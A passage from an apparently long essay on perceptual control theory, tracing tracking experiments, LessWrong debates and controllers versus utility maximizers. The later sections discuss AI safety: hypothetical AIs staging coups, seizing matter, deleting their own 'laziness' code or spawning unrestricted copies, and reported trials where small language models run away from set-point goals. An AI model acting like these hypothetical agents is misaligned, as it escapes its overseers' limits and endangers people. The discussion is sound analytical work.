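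The first half of that conclusion supports PCT. But the experiment also counts against the claim that the law is a by-product. The mouse's path satisfies the same identity as the cursor's but does not follow the law, so the identity cannot be what produces the law. Marken and Shaffer suggested that people may hold something like *D* constant, which is an ordinary hypothesis that researchers could check with the Test. They also reported that a control model reproduced the mouse movements with an average correlation of 0.995. Any controller that kept the cursor on the ellipse would produce a high correlation, because it would have to cancel the same disturbance with nearly the same movements.

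Two of Zago's co-authors then produced some of the better support for Powers's hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021) built a four-jointed arm with two levels of controllers. The upper level used a camera and a pressure-sensitive tablet, and its outputs set the references for a faster lower level that sensed the arm's position. The researchers did not program the arm to plan its paths, but its curved movements followed the power law, and in straight movements its speed rose and fell smoothly, as a human hand's does. It could still reach and track after they blocked its wrist, tilted the writing surface, fitted a tool to the hand or rotated the camera. Like Kennaway's walking robot, the arm stores the lengths of its limbs. It shows that Powers's design can produce such movements, though people may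 produce them differently.

More recent work further weakens the claim that the power law is a statistical by-product. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories*, Tyler et al. (2025) studied people drawing complex shapes from memory without visual feedback. Speed rose more steeply with radius than the power law allows, then levelled off in shallow curves. This pattern was close to the predictions of the minimum-jerk principle, under which the hand moves so as to minimise changes in acceleration.

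### The complaint about fitted parameters

LessWrong's reference page *Perceptual control theory* calls the experimental results "lackluster" and says that the correct ones may be due more to parameter-fitting than to PCT. The criticism concerns one technical report, in which Marken modelled doctors' mistakes in writing prescriptions.

Marken's model had a controller for each of four components of a prescription: the drug, the dosage, the route by which the patient takes it, and everything else. Each controller had its own adjustable parameter, and the data were the shares of errors that fell in each component. A commenter on the forum showed that adjusting one parameter could move that component's share anywhere between 0 and 1. The model could therefore have matched any four shares, including invented ones, so its fit to the data was no evidence for it.

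The criticism is correct, but it doesn't apply to the tracking studies. Parker and colleagues fitted four parameters to about 54,000 cursor positions per person and then predicted new runs with different targets. A model that had only overfitted the first session would have failed to predict the second. The prescription model is closer to what PCT must explain to be a general theory of behaviour, but it provided no evidence for the theory.

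### Why self-help techniques stop working

In 2009 the argument on LessWrong was about more complicated behaviour. Eby wanted to explain why people abandon a productivity technique that works for them, or find that it has stopped working. He proposed that some control circuits oppose success. In early human groups, he argued, looking useless could be fatal, so people acquired circuits that keep them away from important tasks at which they might fail. When a new technique starts to work, those circuits register an error, setting off reorganization that continues until the person no longer uses the technique.

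Sotala found this plausible and recognized such a circuit in himself. If he had done no work by late morning, he grew anxious, as though something were comparing the day's accomplishments with a reference. The anxiety often stopped him from starting at all. In *Controlling your inner control circuits*, he admitted that Eby cited few sources and no peer-reviewed experiments. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that the initial excitement about a new method wears off.

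SilasBarta, who had earlier argued with Kennaway about models, was willing to try Eby's methods but thought the explanations were common sense in new vocabulary, since people already knew that it helps to think through their fears. A technique's success could be explained in PCT by saying that it had reset the references, and its failure by saying that other circuits had counteracted the change, so SilasBarta asked what the theory ruled out.

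Eby replied that the full PCT model is Turing complete, and asked what it could be expected to rule out. A system is Turing complete if, given enough time and memory, it can be set up to carry out any computation that a computer can. SilasBarta answered that the programming language C is Turing complete too. Some C program could imitate a human being, but nobody learns psychology from that. This was a good answer, because if some arrangement of controllers can produce any given behaviour, observing that behaviour does not support the theory until someone specifies the arrangement.

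Eby's better reply was that predictions come from knowing what a particular person controls. The Test can supply that knowledge, and an experimenter can find out what a rat controls by pressing a bar without explaining how the rat recognizes the bar. SilasBarta still objected that, to say someone controls for the attractiveness of a partner, a theorist would have to specify how the brain turns the sight of a person into a level of attractiveness, which was most of the original problem.

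Eby also predicted that higher controllers work more slowly than lower ones, which he thought was unique to PCT. The arm that springs up before it drops fits this prediction, but many other layered systems would behave the same way, since a level that waits for results from the levels below it has to be slower. Eby's other example was that a person who loses one symptom under hypnosis later develops another, after a delay that PCT could explain. SilasBarta found an article reporting that researchers had looked for such substitution and failed to find it. Eby said that the article concerned a different, Freudian version of the idea.

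By the end of the discussion, SilasBarta had reproduced some of Powers's simulations and agreed that PCT "definitely looks scientific for the low level systems". In a parallel thread, Kennaway claimed less for the theory than Eby did. He compared it to the discovery that neurons do the thinking, which gave researchers a starting point but did not explain behaviour such as courtship.

The low-level claims survive this dispute because they can be tested. If a driver controls lane position, the car should hold its line in a wind the driver cannot feel, and if it drifts, the claim is false. Someone could test Sotala's circuit in a similar way by arranging an unusually easy morning, so that he had finished a normal day's work by noon. If he controls the amount he gets done, he should then slow down. But if he kept working, a defender could say that he was really controlling for looking busy, or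 for being a responsible person. Each new guess would need its own test, and Eby reported none. Eby's account of self-help may be right, and his methods may help people either way, but the success of the tracking models is almost no evidence for his account.

### Where perceptions come from

SilasBarta's question about attractiveness is a case of a more general objection, made in a blog post cited on LessWrong, that PCT does not explain what perceptual information consists of or where it comes from. A thermostat's perception is easy to explain because a strip of metal bends with the heat. But a person running to catch something could be using any of several features of its image, and PCT does not predict which.

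PCT researchers test candidates for the variable a person is controlling. Marken and Shaffer report that when people chased toy helicopters, a model that controlled the vertical velocity of the image did better than one that controlled its acceleration, the usual assumption. The blog's author doubted that velocity was right and thought people control the image's path instead. Experiments can settle such a question, but the theory gives little help in choosing what to test. For a variable like "being responsible", nobody has candidates precise enough to test.

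Predictive processing, a rival theory of the brain, has more to offer here. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the two. According to LessWrong, Scott Alexander has suggested that PCT is analogous to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's general version of this idea. For example, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already at the cup, and the muscles act until the prediction comes true. The prediction corresponds to PCT's reference level, and the prediction error corresponds to PCT's error.

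Predictive processing also allows the error to be removed by changing the prediction. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder looks again and sees a coat, without moving anything. In a PCT controller the error only drives output, and the theory has no comparable account of how a perception gets corrected. However, PCT distinguishes wanting from expecting. A hungry person may want a meal but not expect one. PCT can describe this as a reference for food and a perception of having none, while predictive processing has to treat the want as a kind of prediction. The two theories predict much the same movement for a hand reaching towards a cup, so a good fit to tracking data is only weak evidence for one over the other.

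## Controllers compared with utility maximizers

In the last of the 2015 posts, Vaniver proposed PCT as a competitor to the utility maximizer, LessWrong's default model of an intelligent agent. Vaniver observed that few members of the forum used the utility maximizer to model themselves or other people.

Vaniver argued that a good model should make a thermostat look simple and a person look complicated. A utility-maximizer model describes both equally briefly, starting with the quantity each one maximizes. Everything that makes the person hard to describe is in the utility function, which the model gives little help in finding. Describing either one as a control system requires listing its feedback loops, and a person has far more of them.

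Maximizing can also take more effort than it saves. Someone about to press a button could in principle calculate which change in the arm's joints would get the fingertip there with the least effort, but the calculation is hard, and neurons use energy too. Vaniver's favourite explanation was that the brain skips this calculation, moves each joint in a direction that brings the finger closer, and corrects the movement on the way.

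Vaniver still preferred utility as a guide to making choices. For an agent with consistent preferences and enough computing power, maximizing expected utility is the mathematically correct way to choose under uncertainty. Utility functions are also easier to prove theorems about, so Vaniver saw little use for control theory in the general problem of keeping an AI's values intact. But control theory might help to preserve human values, if people are built from controllers.

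### Three agents in one room

In the comments, Eby said that PCT explained why people are mostly satisficers, who stop at good enough. Vaniver replied that a controller is not a satisficer either, and wrote out three agents, where *u* is the effort and *x* the result:

- The maximizer picks the *u* that makes *x* as large as possible.
- The satisficer picks the smallest *u* for which *x* is at least *x*_min. (Vaniver called this one lazy, since a satisficer in general need not save effort.)
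- The controller sets *u* = −*k*(*x* − *x*_ref), which is the cruise control's rule in other letters.

Suppose a maximizer, a satisficer and a controller each run a machine that can heat or cool a room with up to 10 kilowatts, and each kilowatt moves the room 3 degrees away from the outdoor temperature. The maximizer maximizes the room's temperature. The satisficer's threshold and the controller's reference are both 20 degrees, and the controller's gain is 3 kilowatts per degree of error.

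| Outdoors | Maximizer | Satisficer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | heats at 10 kW, room 35° | heats at 5 kW, room 20° | heats at 4.5 kW, room 18.5° |
| 11° | heats at 10 kW, room 41° | heats at 3 kW, room 20° | heats at 2.7 kW, room 19.1° |
| 26° | heats at 10 kW, room 56° | off, room 26° | cools at 1.8 kW, room 20.6° |
| −25° | heats at 10 kW, room 5° | no solution | heats at 10 kW, room 5° |

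On the hot day the satisficer does nothing, because 26 degrees is above its threshold, while the controller treats too much heat as an error. On the coldest night no setting reaches 20 degrees, so the satisficer's rule gives no answer, but the controller still runs at full power. Vaniver connected this with a story from a workshop on AI and ethics, where a researcher described a simulated robot that was proved to save a person from falling into a hole whenever it could find a plan that worked. Someone in an earlier audience had asked why the robot didn't try even when it knew it would fail. The question makes no sense for a maximizer or a satisficer, but it does for a controller, because a controller's effort depends on the size of the error, not the chance of success.

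The table is unfair to the maximizer, because a maximizer's utility need not increase with warmth. If its utility were highest at 20 degrees and it had the outdoor temperature as an input, it would hold the room at exactly 20 on the first three days and outperform the controller. A maximizer can therefore have a set point as its goal.

Vaniver thought controllers might also suggest different predictions about AI. Someone had once told Vaniver that a street-lighting AI might destroy the sun to keep the streets from getting too bright. Vaniver suggested that it might buy umbrellas instead. A linear controller's effort is proportional to the excess light, so a small excess would produce a small response. But Vaniver did not push this argument far. If the AI used an optimizer to decide how to reduce the error, umbrellas would no longer be a safe prediction, since optimizers often find solutions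 their makers never considered. Even output that looks simple, such as text, can have large effects if people read it.

### Two controllers and one variable

Utility theory has trouble explaining why people are often unable to choose between options whose results they know. A maximizer would compare the options' utilities and choose the one with the higher total. In a passage that Vaniver quotes in *Behavior*, Powers explained this indecision as a conflict between two controllers that have different references for the same variable.

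Suppose two people share the room, each with a 10-kilowatt machine. One machine's reference is 18 degrees and the other's is 24, and each reaches full power when the room is one degree from its reference. If it is 20 degrees outdoors, the first machine cools at full power, the second heats at full power, and the room stays at 20. If the weather warms to 22, so does the room. Anywhere between 19 and 23 degrees, the outputs cancel and neither machine controls the temperature.

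If it is 26 degrees outdoors, the room gets close enough to 24 for the heating machine to reduce its output slightly, and the temperature settles at 23.1. Together, the machines then use about 19 kilowatts to produce 1 kilowatt of cooling. From outside, they look like one weak controller with a reference somewhere in the middle, which Powers called a "virtual reference level", surrounded by a zone with little or no control.

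Powers's human example is a man who wants to be nice but also strong and self-sufficient. If others coax him, he begins to warm up, then feels manipulated and says something cutting. If they treat him unfairly, he starts to defend himself, then feels remorse and softens his defense with a giggle. Otherwise his attitude drifts with his circumstances.

This is a good description of a certain kind of dithering, and it explains why a person can be exhausted by a decision without making progress on it. But it doesn't show that two controllers are responsible, because a maximizer whose utilities were hard to calculate would hesitate too. Vaniver used the account only to describe people, and thought that someone in such a conflict would usually do better to work out the right trade-off and choose.

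### Weighing gambles

Kaj Sotala raised the most serious problem with using controllers to model choice. He asked how a controller would decide between two actions, each with some probability of creating new lives and some probability of killing people. A utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, but the controller's rule has no term for probability.

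Vaniver answered that a designer would have to add a way to represent probabilities and a way to look ahead. The controller's perception could be a distribution of possible outcomes, which a simulator would supply for each plan. The error would measure how far that distribution was from the desired one. The system could start on the first tolerable plan and switch whenever the simulator produced a better one. This would suit an agent that has to act while still thinking, though it would favour whichever plan came first.

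But the controller would still need a way to tell which distribution was better. Suppose the reference is 20 degrees and there are two ways to repair the heating. One will certainly give 16 degrees, and the other has equal chances of giving 20 or 13. The certain repair leaves an error of 4 and the gamble an average error of 3.5, so the gamble looks better. If the designer squares the errors first to give large ones more weight, the certain repair scores 16 and the gamble averages 24.5, so the certain repair looks better. The rule *u* = −*k*(*x* − *x*_ref) doesn't specify which measure to use. Vaniver conceded that the function needed for the comparison would be what the other framework calls a utility function.

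Sotala had also hoped that controllers might avoid a problem with bounded utility functions, which can treat a universe with 10^18 tortured people as no worse than one with more. Vaniver thought a controller would have much the same problem because its effort is limited. The heating controller does the same thing at −25 degrees as at −50. The limit is on what the agent can do rather than how much it can care, but Vaniver wasn't sure this made a real difference.

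### What counts as maximizing

Even if a controller can be given a utility function, whether it is a utility maximizer depends on what the phrase means. Vaniver distinguished two senses. In the strong sense, an agent simulates the future, scores the possible outcomes with a utility function and takes the action with the best score. In the weak sense, an observer describes whatever the agent does as maximizing utility. A thermostat maximizes utility only in the weak sense, which fits every agent and so cannot be used to predict behaviour. PCT has a similar weakness, as SilasBarta had complained, because enough control loops can imitate any behaviour.

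An exchange between Kennaway and Scott Alexander shows why the choice of description matters. In a series of LessWrong posts, Alexander imagined a robot programmed to look for blue objects and fire a laser at them. It seems to have the goal of minimizing blue, but it does nothing to stop someone from fitting it with a colour-inverting lens and does not try to remove the lens. Alexander concluded that the robot had no goal in his sense. A robot that really wanted to kill terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars, because more terrorists would survive if the hacker succeeded.

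Kennaway interpreted the robot as a control system in which the controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference is zero, and the output is the laser. On this reading, the robot's only goal is to keep the error at zero, and any wish for it to be the best possible destroyer of blue objects belongs to its designers. Alexander objected that the program contained no such variable. It looked to him like pure stimulus and response, with blue triggering the laser. Kennaway replied that a thermostat on a workbench looks like that too, but becomes a control system in a room where its output changes what it senses. Similarly, he argued, the robot becomes a control system in a world where lasers destroy blue things.

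Both accounts describe the same device correctly. The lens affects the robot as the candle affects the thermostat beside it, since the robot goes on removing what looks blue to it. The useful distinction is between this robot, which shoots blue things but doesn't resist the hacker, and the one that does resist. Calling this robot a maximizer in the strong sense would lead people to expect it to resist.

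Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, made a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many possibilities and keep the best, as when a program tests thousands of designs. Demski's standard example of control is a guided missile, which flies only one path and has to steer as it goes. It hits a small target only in the sense that most other paths it could have taken would have missed.

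Vaniver welcomed the distinction between selection and control but had become less sure what it could be used to predict. A robot that works one way can imitate a robot that works the other way. A missile could also carry a computer that simulates a thousand paths and picks one, which puts selection inside a controller. Vaniver concluded that the distinction helps people imagine more kinds of AI but does little to rule any out.

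### The 2025 dispute about safer AI

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series by a group of pseudonymous bloggers, explains human psychology with feedback loops it calls governors. In the part on AI, the bloggers recommend building artificial minds from governors too. They consider any agent that maximizes a reward dangerous, because its designers will almost always reward something slightly different from what they meant, and because no amount of reward is enough for it. In their account, people and animals instead try to bring many errors to zero and rest when they succeed, like someone on a beach in Tahiti with a drink.

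Slime Mold Time Mold compare two AIs for the US Postal Service. One is rewarded for each package it delivers, and would pursue more deliveries until it had destroyed life on earth. The other minimizes delivery time. It might stage a coup to stop anyone sending packages, but would become inactive once there were none. Slime Mold Time Mold concede that control systems can fail by oscillating, overreacting or giving up, and that this can be disastrous in a nuclear power plant, but they argue that it would not destroy the universe.

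The part on AI does not mention Powers. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the bloggers said they began writing about cybernetics after a book on obesity led them to think about behaviour in terms of thermostats and set points. A governor has a target and an error signal, like a controller in PCT. But governors compete by voting for actions, while Powers's higher controllers set references for lower ones. The dispute is therefore more about feedback control in general than about his theory.

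Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, answered in *Re SMTM* (2025). He accepted that feedback control matters in the brain, but thought that drives such as hunger mostly act by supplying rewards, which then train a person's voluntary behaviour. On this view people are not an example of intelligence without reward. He made four main objections to the safety argument:

- Minimizing a quantity is the same as maximizing its negative, so choosing minimizers changes nothing by itself.
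- People will build open-ended agents anyway. Some will do it by accident, and others because they want an AI that can make a billion dollars by creative planning.
- A "lazy" AI that stops at good enough might delete the code that makes it lazy or start a copy without it, since this takes little effort and gets slightly better results.
- Humans are feedback systems too, and they seek power when they care about a future outcome.

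The last objection is to instrumental convergence, safety researchers' expectation that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as money and staying switched on. Slime Mold Time Mold wrote that this "is not a problem for cybernetic agents", because people and animals don't spend their free time gathering power, and people often watch TV instead.

Byrnes replied with the case of Joe, an ambitious startup founder. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's two children in exactly ten years. Joe will try to get money for guards, make friends with the police chief, and stay alive until then. He will also avoid drugs or Buddhist enlightenment if they might make him content to let things happen. Byrnes thinks people usually don't behave like this because they have social and moral drives that make them follow norms, and that a designer would have to build those drives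 into an AI separately.

### Present errors and predicted ones

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of system. A thermostat reacts to its current error, while a planner with a set-point goal predicts errors and acts to prevent them. Joe's children are alive, so his current error is zero, and everything he does is a response to an error he predicts ten years from now. In Byrnes's more ordinary example, people sometimes avoid drinking water so that they won't need a toilet later, even though the governor for that need has no error at the time.

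The claim that an agent rests at zero error is true of a thermostat, but it is true of a planner only if the planner is also certain that no errors will occur later. Suppose a planner wants to keep a room at 20 degrees all winter and its heater has a 1% chance of failing. Adding a spare with the same independent risk cuts the chance of having no working heater to 0.01%, and a second spare cuts it to 0.0001%. The target is modest, but the planner can always make success a little more likely. A reader made this point in the comments on the postal example, arguing that an AI that can plan a coup to stop the mail could also plan to seize all the matter it can reach, so that nobody ever sends a package again.

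The objection that a lazy AI might remove its own laziness also applies only to AIs that plan, because a thermostat cannot consider changing itself. Whether it holds for a planner depends on what makes the planner lazy. If the AI simply stops searching early, removing that limit gets it more of what it wants. If it prefers to use less effort, working harder may be worse by its own standards, though it could still start a copy that isn't lazy if it only cares about its own effort.

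The sign change is correct but does little to settle the comparison, because delivery time cannot go below zero, while the number of packages has no obvious upper limit. The important differences are whether the goal has a limit and whether the agent plans. The prediction that people will build open-ended agents anyway is the most damaging of the four to the proposal, because it would apply even if controllers were perfectly safe, though it is not evidence that they are unsafe.

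A purely reactive controller can also be dangerous if its reference is badly chosen. Slime Mold Time Mold warn against making a controller target a rate of change. Their example is a greenhouse AI told to double its plants every week. Starting from 100 plants, it would need more than 100 million after 20 weeks. Vaniver had suggested that people may control rates of change, which would explain why they often prefer rising payments to falling ones with the same total. If so, an AI that copied human control systems could also end up controlling rates of change.

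### Language models with set-point goals

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* that AI should have goals with an upper limit. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether existing models can pursue such goals. They gave simple tasks to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 10 trials of 100 steps each. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity, and its reward fell if the quantity went too far either way. Both models mostly succeeded.

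When both models had to keep two independent quantities near 100, they often started well and then failed. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within 10 units of the target for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume one, which finished 227 units above the target. In the worst trial shown, it finished 10,978 units above the target, and near the end it consumed another 320 units when the quantity was already more than 10,000 too high. A rule that consumed only enough to make up a shortfall would never have added to a surplus.

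Another task rewarded the models for collecting two goods, with less reward for each extra unit of the same good. They could collect 10 units per step in total, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped collecting one good after ten steps and ended with 154 units of it and 1,076 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that an explicit hint to balance the goods helped considerably, though some failures remained. Models that started failing usually did not recover.

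Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimizers, but they make no claim about the mechanism. One of their suggestions is that training adds up different rewards in a way that favours maximizing one of them. Another is that the models copy their own recent actions. The worst trial fits the copying explanation well. Apart from a few interruptions, the amounts consumed went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 325, which looks more like continuing a number series than trying to consume as much as possible.

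The trials show that an agent can be told its set points, receive correct feedback at every step, and still not behave like a controller. They don't test what Slime Mold Time Mold proposed, since neither model was built from feedback controllers. The published excerpts illustrate kinds of failure, but the paper gives no overall failure rates. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026.
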